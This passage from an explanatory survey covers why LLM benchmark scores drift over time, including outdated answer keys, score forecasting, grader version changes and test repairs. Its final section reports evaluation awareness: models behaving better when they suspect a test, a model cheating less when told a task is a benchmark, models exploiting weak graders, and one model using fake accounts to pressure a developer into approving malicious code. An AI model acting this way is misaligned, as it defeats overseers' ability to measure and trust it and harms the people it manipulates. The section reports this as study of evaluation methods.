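The loss grew smoothly with the number of years between training and testing, and it was larger when the training text was older than the test text, as it always is for a model in use. Commercial models learn from many years of text at once, so the size of these losses doesn't apply to them, but the direction probably does. *Time-Incremental Continued Pretraining of LLMs* (2026) cites earlier evidence that models do worse on text from after their training cutoff, the date at which their training data ends. Its own experiments suggest that a model trained further on newer text can learn recent facts while forgetting few old ones.

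### Correct answers marked wrong

A factual benchmark can go out of date as well. SelfAware, a benchmark from 2023, includes a question about the world's most populous country, with China as the stored answer. India has since overtaken China, so the benchmark marks the correct answer, India, as wrong.

Jiang, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *When Benchmarks Age*, measured how often this happens. They picked out the questions in five well-known benchmarks whose answers can change over time, and had a search system find the current answers in July 2025. For question $i$, let $y_i$ be the stored answer, $y_i^*$ the current one and $\hat y_i$ the model's. Over $n$ such questions, the share of outdated answers and the share of replies that are correct but marked wrong are

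$$\text{Drift} = \frac1n\sum_i \mathbf 1[y_i\ne y_i^*], \qquad \text{Misleading} = \frac1n\sum_i \mathbf 1[\hat y_i=y_i^*\ \text{and}\ \hat y_i\neq y_i]$$

| Benchmark | Released | Stored answers outdated | Llama 3.2 3B correct but marked wrong | GPT-4o-mini correct but marked wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | 2017 | 37.1% | 9.2% | 19.9% |
| BoolQ | 2019 | 63.8% | 8.7% | 17.1% |
| Natural Questions | 2019 | 24.2% | 9.5% | 24.1% |
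| TruthfulQA | 2022 | 36.9% | 10.6% | 23.1% |
| SelfAware | 2023 | 28.3% | 10.5% | 22.1% |

These are percentages of the time-sensitive questions, not of whole benchmarks, so the effect on a published score is smaller.

The figures are also rough. BoolQ consists of yes/no questions, so two sets of random answers would disagree only about half the time, and a 64% disagreement rate is suspiciously high. For the Natural Questions figures to be right, GPT-4o-mini would have to give the new answer to nearly every question whose answer had changed, which is hard to believe of a small model from 2024. More likely, the matching was inconsistent and sometimes treated two wordings of one answer as different answers. When people checked 105 of the search system's answers, about 90% of them agreed with the evidence it had found.

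Jiang and colleagues suggest that newer models are affected more because they have learned more of the current answers. But Llama 3.2 3B, from September 2024, had a lower rate than Llama 2 7B, from July 2023, on all five benchmarks. General ability may matter more than release date. All eight models in the study were small or are now old, so nobody knows the rates for current ones.

An outdated benchmark also gives credit for outdated answers. Suppose that on 100 questions it wrongly rejects 15 current answers and wrongly accepts 12 old ones. The score is only 3 points too low, although 27 answers are marked incorrectly. When Qwen2.5 7B answered BoolQ questions without the background passages, its score understated its real accuracy by 2.7 points. With the passages, which are as old as the questions, the score overstated its accuracy by 12.2 points, because the model took more outdated answers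 from the text.

Putting a date in the question, as SimpleQA Verified does, prevents both mistakes. *Rethinking the Evaluation of LLM Fact-Checkers* (2026) similarly judges every claim as of a stated time. But such a test can't show whether a model knows how things stand today. *ViAdminShift* (2026) tests this using Vietnam's 2025 reform of its administrative units. It stores the answers from before and after the reform, so a grader can tell an outdated answer from an ordinary error. It also includes units that the reform didn't change, as a control. The format of the question also matters. On an earlier benchmark that *ViAdminShift* describes, models often chose the current answer from a list but gave the old one when answering in their own words.

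Tests of web agents go out of date even faster, because websites change their layout and remove features. *An Illusion of Progress?* (2025) found that 47% of the older tasks it examined no longer worked or had outdated reference solutions. *RMSWeb* (2026) moved old travel dates in another benchmark into the future, but still had to drop 55 of that benchmark's 643 tasks. It ran all its models within the same period, because scores from different months may not be comparable.

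### Predicting next year's score

A model's average score over old and new questions may be a poor guide to how it will do on future ones. Thomas and colleagues tested this on 12 datasets of dated items, including news questions, patents, court decisions and reports of software vulnerabilities. They gave the items to 19 open models (13 models, plus versions of six of them with reasoning switched on) and scored each model separately on the items from each year or month. The models did not change, so any trend comes from the items and how well each model's training prepared it for them.

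Such trends can go up or down. Two versions of GPT-5.6, Sol and Luna, did worse on later years of SCIDOCA, where the model must identify which paper a scientific passage cites. Both did better on later years of StreamingQA, which asks about news from 2007 to 2020. A training cutoff can't explain the StreamingQA result, because GPT-5.6 came out years after the last article. The SCIDOCA decline may be due to longer reference lists, which make the task harder because the model chooses among all the papers cited in the source.

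The researchers then used past scores to predict the next one. The usual practice corresponds to the mean of all past scores. The simplest alternative is to use only the latest. Exponential smoothing lies between the two, with an estimate $\ell_t$ that moves part of the way towards each new score $s_t$:

$$\ell_t = \alpha s_t + (1-\alpha)\,\ell_{t-1}$$

Suppose a model scores 80, 76, 70 and 66 in four successive years, and 63 in the fifth. With $\alpha = 0.7$ and a starting value of 80, the smoothed estimate is 77.2 after the second year, 72.2 after the third and 67.8 after the fourth.

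| Method | Prediction | Error |
|---|---|---|
| Mean of all four years | 73 | 10 |
| Smoothed value | 67.8 | 4.8 |
| Latest year | 66 | 3 |
| Straight line through the four years | 61 | 2 |

The straight line gives the best forecast here because the scores fall at a nearly steady rate. Real scores are less regular, and on the yearly data the line was a less accurate forecast than the latest score. The next table gives the average errors in percentage points. LiveCodeBench, a set of programming-contest problems, was not one of the 12 datasets, and its figures come from the published results of 28 models. Chronos-2 is a ready-made forecasting model.

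| Method | 12 datasets, yearly | 10 datasets, monthly | LiveCodeBench, monthly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean of all past scores | 3.08 | 2.16 | 15.49 |
| Straight line | 2.76 | 1.53 | 8.54 |
| Smoothing | 2.09 | 1.37 | 9.07 |
| Latest score | 2.00 | 1.74 | 8.51 |
| Chronos-2 | 1.94 | 1.34 | 8.84 |

Using the latest score instead of the mean cut the error by about a third for yearly scores, a fifth for monthly scores and 45% on LiveCodeBench. The yearly and monthly reductions are only about 1.1 and 0.4 points. Smoothing did better than the latest score on the 10 monthly datasets, probably because a month has fewer items than a year, which makes its score noisier.

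LiveCodeBench may be a special case because models may have seen its older problems in training, which would inflate the old scores and make the mean a worse predictor. Thomas and colleagues checked this by using only problems released after each model's training cutoff, both for the score being predicted and for the past scores used to predict it. The latest score still cut the error by 39%.

The age of a score can also affect which model a company chooses. When models sorted scientific papers by subject, Llama 3.1 70B had the highest historical mean score in all 11 years tested, but Qwen3 32B with reasoning did best in 10 of them. With yearly data, methods that took time into account roughly halved the share of choices that lost more than two points of accuracy.

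With monthly data, however, the latest score led to worse choices between models than the mean did, even though it predicted the scores better. Most of its advantage came from reducing errors that all models shared. If June's questions are five points easier for every model, predictions based on May's scores will be five points too low for all of them, but the ranking will still be right. When the researchers removed the shared error, the latest score's advantage over the mean fell from 19.8% to 3.3%. Chronos-2 kept an advantage of 23% and also chose models better. A company can therefore use last month's score to predict whether a model will pass a fixed mark, but it needs more history to choose between models.

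### New users and a "73% loss"

Prompts also change when different people start using a model. *Measuring Distribution Shift in User Prompts and Its Effects on LLM Performance* (Seegmiller and Preum, 2026), presented at the ACL conference on computational linguistics, uses English prompts from WildChat, a public collection of conversations with OpenAI's models from April 2023 to May 2024. Seegmiller and Preum grouped the prompts by time, location and type of user (how early people joined and how much they wrote). They then fine-tuned three open models on each of the 27 resulting training sets, producing 81 fine-tuned models.

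They then tested the models in 192 settings, where the test prompts came from a later period, another user group or another place. In each setting, GPT-4o compared the model's reply to each prompt with that of a copy of the same base model fine-tuned on prompts that matched the test. The "73% average loss" is the share of these comparisons that the mismatched model lost. It does not mean that accuracy fell by 73%, because a model could lose every comparison and still give good answers.

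| Difference between training and test prompts | Lost | Won | Similarity of prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time | 44% | 37% | 0.54 |
| User group | 87% | 2% | 0.61 |
| Location | 88% | 1% | 0.05 |

The similarity score, MAUVE, runs from 0 to 1, and random samples from the whole collection score 0.96. The average is 73%, but the rows differ widely. Nearly all of the dramatic result comes from user groups and locations. Models trained on older prompts did only slightly worse than their opponents, though the gap tended to widen with the age of the training prompts.

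The size of the prompt shift can't explain these losses, since prompts from different user groups were more alike than prompts from different periods. The matched models may instead have learned the habits of a few individuals whose prompts were in both the training and test sets. Heavy users repeatedly sent the same template with small changes, and two of the sample prompts from Pennsylvania ask for scripts about college sports. Seegmiller and Preum removed identical prompts, but they don't report keeping each person's prompts in only one of the two sets.

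The result is a useful warning for a company that fine-tunes a small model on its first customers' requests and then sells it to others. It probably doesn't carry over to frontier models, which learn from far more varied instructions. The study's models had 7 to 14 billion parameters and trained on 5,000 to 10,000 prompts each. The 14-billion-parameter model lost about as often as the 7-billion one, but nobody ran the comparison on a larger model. The change in prompts, however, applies to every model. In a small sample that the researchers read, later prompts were longer and had more detailed formatting instructions, so a benchmark of short questions from 2023 may no longer resemble what people ask.

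### Benchmarks with new questions

Some benchmarks regularly replace or add questions, mainly because seeing the answers in training can greatly inflate a model's scores. *Temporal Leakage in LLM Backtesting* (Zhang and Stadie, 2026) analysed an experiment in which researchers planted benchmark questions and answers in the training data of an 8-billion-parameter model. One copy of each question made little difference, but 16 copies raised accuracy by about 21 points and 256 copies by 40.

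LiveCodeBench collects new contest problems with their dates, so testers can use only those from after a model's cutoff. *SWE-rebench* (2025) does something similar with real software bugs and puts an asterisk beside any model released after the start of the test period. But new questions may also be harder or easier than the old ones. A standard model from educational testing, item response theory, gives the chance of a correct answer as

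$$P = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(\theta-b)}}$$

where $\theta$ is the test taker's ability and $b$ the difficulty of the item. With $\theta = 1$, a model gets 73% of items of difficulty 0 right but only 50% of items of difficulty 1. Anyone who saw only the two scores could conclude that the model had got much worse.

Zhang and Stadie note that LiveCodeBench's later contests are harder. *CurveShift* (2026) warns that if each model is tested only on problems published after its release, differences in scores partly reflect differences between the problems. *LiveCodeBench Pro* (2025) criticises LiveCodeBench for relying on raw accuracy, which doesn't account for difficulty. Difficulty doesn't always rise, though. In *SWE-bench Goes Live!* (2025), an agent using Claude 3.7 Sonnet fixed about the same share of software issues from each quarter between early 2024 and early 2025.

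A fall in scores after the training cutoff is therefore weak evidence that older answers had leaked. Zhang and Stadie asked five leading models about real events decided after the models' cutoffs. No answer could have leaked, yet four of the five did significantly better on the earlier half of the questions, relative to a crowd of human forecasters. Each model had a different cutoff and so a different test period. When they gave all five models the same short period, the gaps shrank to almost nothing. They conclude that models know more about events close to their cutoff.

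The wording of the questions also matters. *Test of Time* (Zhang, Dev and colleagues, 2025) used two kinds of question based on scientific papers. On fill-in-the-blank questions taken directly from the abstracts, accuracy was generally lower for papers published after the cutoff. On 1,643 multi-step problems that a language model wrote from the papers' theorems, accuracy was about 2 points higher after the cutoff. Similarly, when a model rewrote LiveCodeBench's problems, the drop seen with the original wording disappeared. A flat score over time therefore doesn't prove that a model never saw the source material.

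Testers can run a second model on both the old and new questions to separate a rise in difficulty from a change in the model. Suppose the first model's score falls from 60% on the old questions to 40% on the new ones, while the second model, whose training data covers the whole period, falls from 80% to 68%. The second model's 12-point fall is an estimate of the effect of harder questions. The remaining 8 points of the first model's 20-point fall would then be due to other causes, such as leaked answers.

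The estimate is only as good as the comparison model. When Zhang and Stadie applied this method to GPT-5 on LiveCodeBench, they got −11.9 points, a result that leaked answers would not normally produce. The comparison models, which had later cutoffs, had coped better with the newer problems than GPT-5 did. A comparison model that is too weak causes the opposite problem. On the forecasting questions, Qwen3.5 35B had a before-and-after gap of 0.060 on the study's scale. Subtracting GPT-5's gap reduced it to 0.020, but subtracting that of GPT-3.5 Turbo, a much older model, left 0.055. (None of the three figures was clearly different from zero.)

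An open-weight model can serve as a fixed reference for a benchmark that gets new questions every month, because testers can keep its weights and run it on each new batch. This works better for programming than for current affairs, where the model's knowledge goes out of date and its score would fall even if the questions were no harder. The batches also have to be large enough. LiveCodeBench's data for April 2025 contains only 12 problems, so one problem changes that month's score by more than 8 points.

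## When the graders and the tests change

The people or programs that mark a model's answers can become stricter or more lenient, and testers sometimes repair or replace the test. Either change can produce a trend in the scores even if the model and the questions users ask stay the same.

### Votes on unchanged models

Chatbot Arena is a public website where visitors write a prompt, read replies from two anonymous models, and vote for one of them, for a tie, or for "both are bad". They see the models' names only after voting. Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026), in *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier*, analysed 1,260,967 of these votes from May 2023 to August 2024. They kept only votes where both models were dated snapshots or had published weights, so in principle neither could change.

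To measure the trend, they compared each pair of models with the same pair in other months:

$$y_{ipt} = \alpha_p + \beta t + \varepsilon_{ipt}$$

Here $y_{ipt}$ is 1 if vote $i$ on pair $p$ in month $t$ was "both are bad" and 0 otherwise, $\alpha_p$ is the pair's baseline, $\beta$ is the monthly change, and $\varepsilon_{ipt}$ is noise. The share of "both are bad" votes averaged 17.1% and rose by 1.71 percentage points a month, or 1.91 points a month in 2024 alone. Fourteen pairs had at least 50 votes in each of two periods, mid-to-late 2023 and February to August 2024. The share rose in all fourteen, from 15.5% to 23.3% overall.

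The ranking of the models hardly changed. In 2024, when voters did pick a winner, they chose the stronger model about two thirds of the time, and that share had a trend of 0.00 points a month. The share had fallen during 2023, when there were far fewer votes. The voters' standard for an acceptable answer seems to have risen, while their view of which answer was better stayed the same.

Chen and colleagues then checked whether something other than the voters' standards could explain the rise:

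| Possible cause | Votes compared | Rise in "both are bad", points a month |
|---|---|---|
| None (main result) | All votes on unchanged pairs | 1.71 |
| Harder prompts | All, adjusted for language, subject and difficulty | 1.63 |
| Harder prompts | Easy English prompts with a single message | 1.30 |
| Different voters | Same voter over time | 1.90 |
| Different voters | Same voter on the same pair, over a month apart | 2.30 |
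| New website design | Within periods between major changes to the voting page | 2.61 |
| New website design | Within periods between any changes to the page | 1.03 |
| Changes in how companies serve the models | Pairs whose answers kept a stable length | 1.16 |

The rise appeared in every check, though its size varied. New voters were also harsher from their first recorded vote, by 1.25 points for each month later they joined. Seeing a strong model didn't make voters harsher on their next vote, so the change seems to build up slowly.

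One explanation is that people had become used to better AI. An average model on the site in August 2024 would be expected to score about 78% against an average one from May 2023. Yet the share of all votes that were "both are bad" was 19.4% in May 2023 and 20.6% in August 2024. This fits Willison's suspicion in 2023 that many complaints about GPT-4 came from users noticing more of its flaws.

The evidence that voters' standards caused the whole rise is weaker. The public log contains no prompts, only labels such as language and difficulty, so it can't show whether experienced users had learned which questions models tend to get wrong. It also identifies voters by network address, so a whole office may count as one voter, and one person may count as several.

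Many of the supposedly frozen models also changed in how long their answers were. Chen and colleagues checked 40 of them, adjusting for the opponent and for the length and language of the prompt, and found that only eight were stable. Llama 3 70B's answers grew by about 6% a month, and Claude 3 Opus's shrank by about 3%. Companies may have changed the system prompts or settings around the models, or users may have asked for different things.

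The long trend also combines many shorter ones. 92% of the votes are from 2024, and half of all votes were on pairs the site used for about two months or less. The data end in August 2024, so they don't show whether people have kept getting harsher with current models.

### Correcting a trend with frozen references

If every model's scores drift by the same amount, testers can estimate the drift from some models and remove it from the others. To correct the scores of one model, $m$, Chen and colleagues first set aside every vote that involved it. From the remaining pairs, they estimated how much more common "both are bad" was in each month than in the starting month, again comparing each pair only with itself:

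$$y_{ipt} = \alpha_p + \gamma_t^{(-m)} + \varepsilon_{ipt}$$

The month effect $\gamma_t^{(-m)}$ is the drift shared by the other models. They then subtracted it from the votes on model $m$ and calculated the trend in what was left:

$$\tilde y_{ipt} = y_{ipt} - \gamma_t^{(-m)}$$

Suppose voters reject both answers in 15% of a model's comparisons in January and 22% in May, while the rate for pairs without that model rises by 6 points. Subtracting those 6 points gives a corrected figure of 16% for May, so only 1 point of the 7-point rise is specific to the model.

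The researchers applied this correction to the 18 frozen models with the most data. Before it, 17 had a significant rise in "both are bad" votes, and a company watching any one of them alone could have concluded that the model was getting worse. The correction cut the average trend from 1.40 to 0.19 points a month. Three models still had a significant rise, and one had a significant fall.

The method removes shared drift whatever its cause, so its success doesn't show that voters became pickier. It would also remove the effect of harder prompts if they affected all models equally. It would hide a real decline that affected all the models at once, so the reference models should run on separate servers from the one being tested if possible. If people now need more from AI, the uncorrected figure better measures how satisfied they are. Chen and colleagues recommend publishing both the corrected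 and uncorrected figures.

Even a frozen model gets new prompts each month. Testers can hold more fixed by saving old prompts with their answers and having people judge them again. The same approach works for grading models, which can mark thousands of saved answers in a day.

### When a new model takes over the grading

A developer may retire a grading model or replace it with a newer version, and the new grader may use the scale differently. In *LLM Judges as Raters*, Sunkavalli (2026) had 12 models mark 977 practice essays for Brazil's national school-leaving exam on a scale of 0 to 1,000. The models included five pairs of older and newer versions, such as Claude Sonnet 4 and 4.5. In all five, the newer version gave significantly different marks to the same essays, with an average difference of up to 133 points.

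Researchers usually check a grader by correlating its marks with human marks, but this doesn't reveal such shifts. If a grader takes 100 points off every essay, its correlation with human marks stays the same. The strictest and most lenient of the 12 graders were 219 points apart on average, yet all 12 had correlations with human marks between 0.47 and 0.56. Marking each essay several times made the average steadier but left it just as far from the human marks.

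To link scores from before and after a change of grader, testers can have the new grader mark the old answers. Let $A$ be last year's answers and $B$ this year's. The change in the published score then has two parts:

$$s_{\text{new}}(B)-s_{\text{old}}(A) = \underbrace{s_{\text{new}}(B)-s_{\text{new}}(A)}_{\text{change in the answers}} + \underbrace{s_{\text{new}}(A)-s_{\text{old}}(A)}_{\text{change of grader}}$$

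Suppose last year's answers scored 70 with the old grader, and this year's answers scored 64 with the new one. If the new grader gives last year's answers 60, the answers have improved by 4 points, and the score fell by 6 only because the new grader is 10 points stricter. Testers need to have kept the old answers and their scores to make this comparison, but they don't need the old grader.

Regrading a sample is often enough to detect a shift. In Sunkavalli's study, regrading 20 essays detected four of the five version changes, and detecting the smallest would have required about 100. Correcting the marks with anchor essays reduced a false decline of 133 points between two groups of students to 0.1 points. But this correction removes only the average shift, so two graders can still disagree about individual essays.

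Some changes are too serious for such a correction. Zhang and Yang (2026), in *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift*, had old and new versions of three open models score the same research proposals. They distinguish three kinds of change, each with its own remedy:

| Effect of the new grader | Evidence | Remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Scores shift up or down together | The average moves but the order stays the same | Adjust the scale |
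| Proposals change places | More pairs swap than when one grader marks twice | Regrade the old answers |
| Scores stop separating good from bad | Most proposals get the same score | Don't use the new grader |

The change from Qwen 3.5 to 3.6 was mostly of the first kind. The new version was more lenient by about a third of a standard deviation and better at telling sound proposals from flawed ones. The new version of Mistral Small, by contrast, gave 93% of 300 proposals the same score. Choosing the top 30% by its scores would have replaced 59% of the proposals that the old version selected.

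The new Mistral model seemed to understand the proposals. Its comments were specific to each one, and when asked only to list defects, it found more in the flawed proposals than in the sound ones. But its scores for the proposals had too little spread, and rewording the prompt restored only some of it. The model did not have this problem when grading code reviews. A grader that works well on one task may therefore need testing again before it grades another.

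The measured difference between two graders also depends on which saved answers they grade. Gemma 4 was stricter than Gemma 3 by 0.30 standard deviations on a specially constructed set of proposals, but by only 0.11 on ordinary ones, which is within the margin of error. Raising all of Gemma 4's scores by 0.30 standard deviations to compensate would have overcorrected the ordinary ones. Zhang and Yang estimate that about 200 grading calls are enough to tell which of the three problems a new grader has, though they chose the thresholds for this check after seeing some of their data.

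A newer or larger grader isn't necessarily better. Yang, Hou and Yang (2026), in *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement*, compared successive sizes of Qwen3 and successive MiniMax releases as graders of the same answers. Only the step from Qwen3's 1.7-billion-parameter model to its 4-billion-parameter model brought a robust improvement.

Changing a grader's instructions can have a similar effect to replacing the grader. *Who Drifted* (2026) develops a way to tell whether a system or its grader has changed. To imitate an unannounced grader update, the paper keeps the same grading model but tells it to be strict and to choose the lower score when in doubt. Testers should save the grading prompt along with the answers.

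### Repairs that change the trend

Repairing a faulty test makes later scores more accurate but can make them incomparable with earlier ones. Rabanser and colleagues, for example, dropped 24 of the 50 airline tasks in τ-bench as faulty. Factual benchmarks also need repairs when their answers become outdated.

Suppose an old agent passes 60% of the 26 sound tasks and a new one passes 90%, and both pass 30% of the 24 faulty ones. The gain depends on which tasks the testers count:

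| Tasks used | Old agent | New agent | Apparent gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 50 for both agents | 45.6% | 61.2% | 15.6 points |
| The 26 sound tasks for both | 60% | 90% | 30 points |
| All 50 for the old agent, 26 for the new | 45.6% | 90% | 44.4 points |

In the first row, the faulty tasks hide nearly half of the improvement. In the third row, repairing the tasks adds about 14 points that don't reflect any improvement in the agents.

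GAIA had a fault that raised scores instead, because agents could look up its answers on the web. An agent that solves 70% of the questions itself and finds leaked answers to a third of the rest would score 80%. If the testers then block those pages, a better agent that solves 75% will seem worse. An agent that searches better may also find more leaked answers, so a leak can exaggerate progress as well as raise every score.

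The work needed to repair an old score depends on the fault. If testers drop a task, they can recalculate the average from the saved results for each task. If the grading was wrong, they can regrade the saved runs. But if the instructions were wrong, the agent has to attempt the task again, which may be impossible once the developer has retired the model. If answers leaked, the saved runs show whether an agent opened a page containing the answer, but not whether the agent would have solved the task without it.

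### Models that recognise a test

A test can also stop measuring the same thing because newer models recognise that they are being tested, which is called evaluation awareness. This matters most for tests of behaviour, such as whether an agent cheats or breaks rules, because a model that recognises the test may behave better than in ordinary use.

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, tests leading models before their release. In December 2026, its researchers Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues reported in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* that many of the properties that let people catch a misbehaving agent were weakening. In 96% of runs of one AISI pre-release test, Claude Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was being evaluated, according to the Chinese news report *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (凤凰网科技, 2026). Google's Gemini 4 Argon wrote in its reasoning that the evaluators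 were reading it.

The 96% figure doesn't show that Mythos 5.2 could tell tests from real work, because a model that wondered about this in every conversation, including real ones, would score 100%. Versions also need to be compared on the same measure, because different measures can move in opposite directions. *Evaluation Awareness*, an article from the policy think tank IAPS, reports that in AISI's tests, Claude Opus 4.6 correctly identified evaluations 80% of the time, up from 72% for its predecessor. But it mentioned being in a test in only 2.3% of interactions, down from 11%. Someone who counted only these mentions would have concluded that awareness was falling.

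Anthropic also looks for evaluation awareness in a model's internal activity. The LessWrong post *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) reports that 43% of Mythos 5.2's test transcripts showed signs of awareness shaping a choice, compared with 32% to 36% for three earlier Claude models. The post's main criticism is that Anthropic doesn't say how much this changed the model's behaviour, or in which direction.

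To see why rising awareness weakens comparisons, let $a$ be the share of test runs in which a model believes it is in a test. If it misbehaves at a rate $m_1$ in those runs and $m_0$ in the others, the measured rate is

$$M = a\,m_1 + (1-a)\,m_0$$

Suppose two versions of a model both misbehave in 5% of runs when they suspect a test and 20% when they don't. If the older one suspects a test 40% of the time and the newer one 90%, the measured rate falls from 14% to 6.5%. The newer version looks more than twice as safe, but it would misbehave just as often as the older one in situations it took to be real.

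There is some evidence of this in recent models. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) took a task designed to tempt models into cheating and added one line saying that the task was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour. Claude Fable 5.2's cheating rate fell from 34% to 7%, while Fable 5.1's fell only from 57% to 53%. Across a larger set of such tests without the added line, Fable 5.2 cheated about 10% of the time and Claude Opus 5.5 about 30%. But peralice thinks that on less obvious tests, Fable 5.2 exploits weak graders about as often as Opus 5.5 does. The experiments took only a couple of days, and peralice calls the results very tentative.

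Awareness of being tested can also make a model look worse than it is. *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness* (Hsu and Arnesen, 2026), from OpenAI, compared six models' behaviour in safety tests with their behaviour in similar situations in real use. All six did worse in the tests. Telling an agent that it was in a test made no significant difference to its score, but telling it what the test measured raised or lowered the score substantially, depending on whether the stated purpose was right or wrong. The gap between tests and real use was largest for the models that most often guessed the purpose wrongly.

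Experts can therefore disagree about why a model's results improved. In an AISI test, Claude Mythos 5 used fake accounts to pressure a real software developer into approving malicious code. Newer models behaved better, but AISI and Anthropic disagree about whether that was because they were trained better or because they were aware of the test, according to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026).

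Testers can try to make their tests harder for models to recognise as tests. AISI built a scaffold that imitates a coding agent at work inside an AI company, and models considered the possibility of a test much less often than in the standard version. Testers can also compare test results with records of real use, as OpenAI has begun to do. But a more realistic test is a new test, so testers must also run older models on it before comparing them with newer ones.
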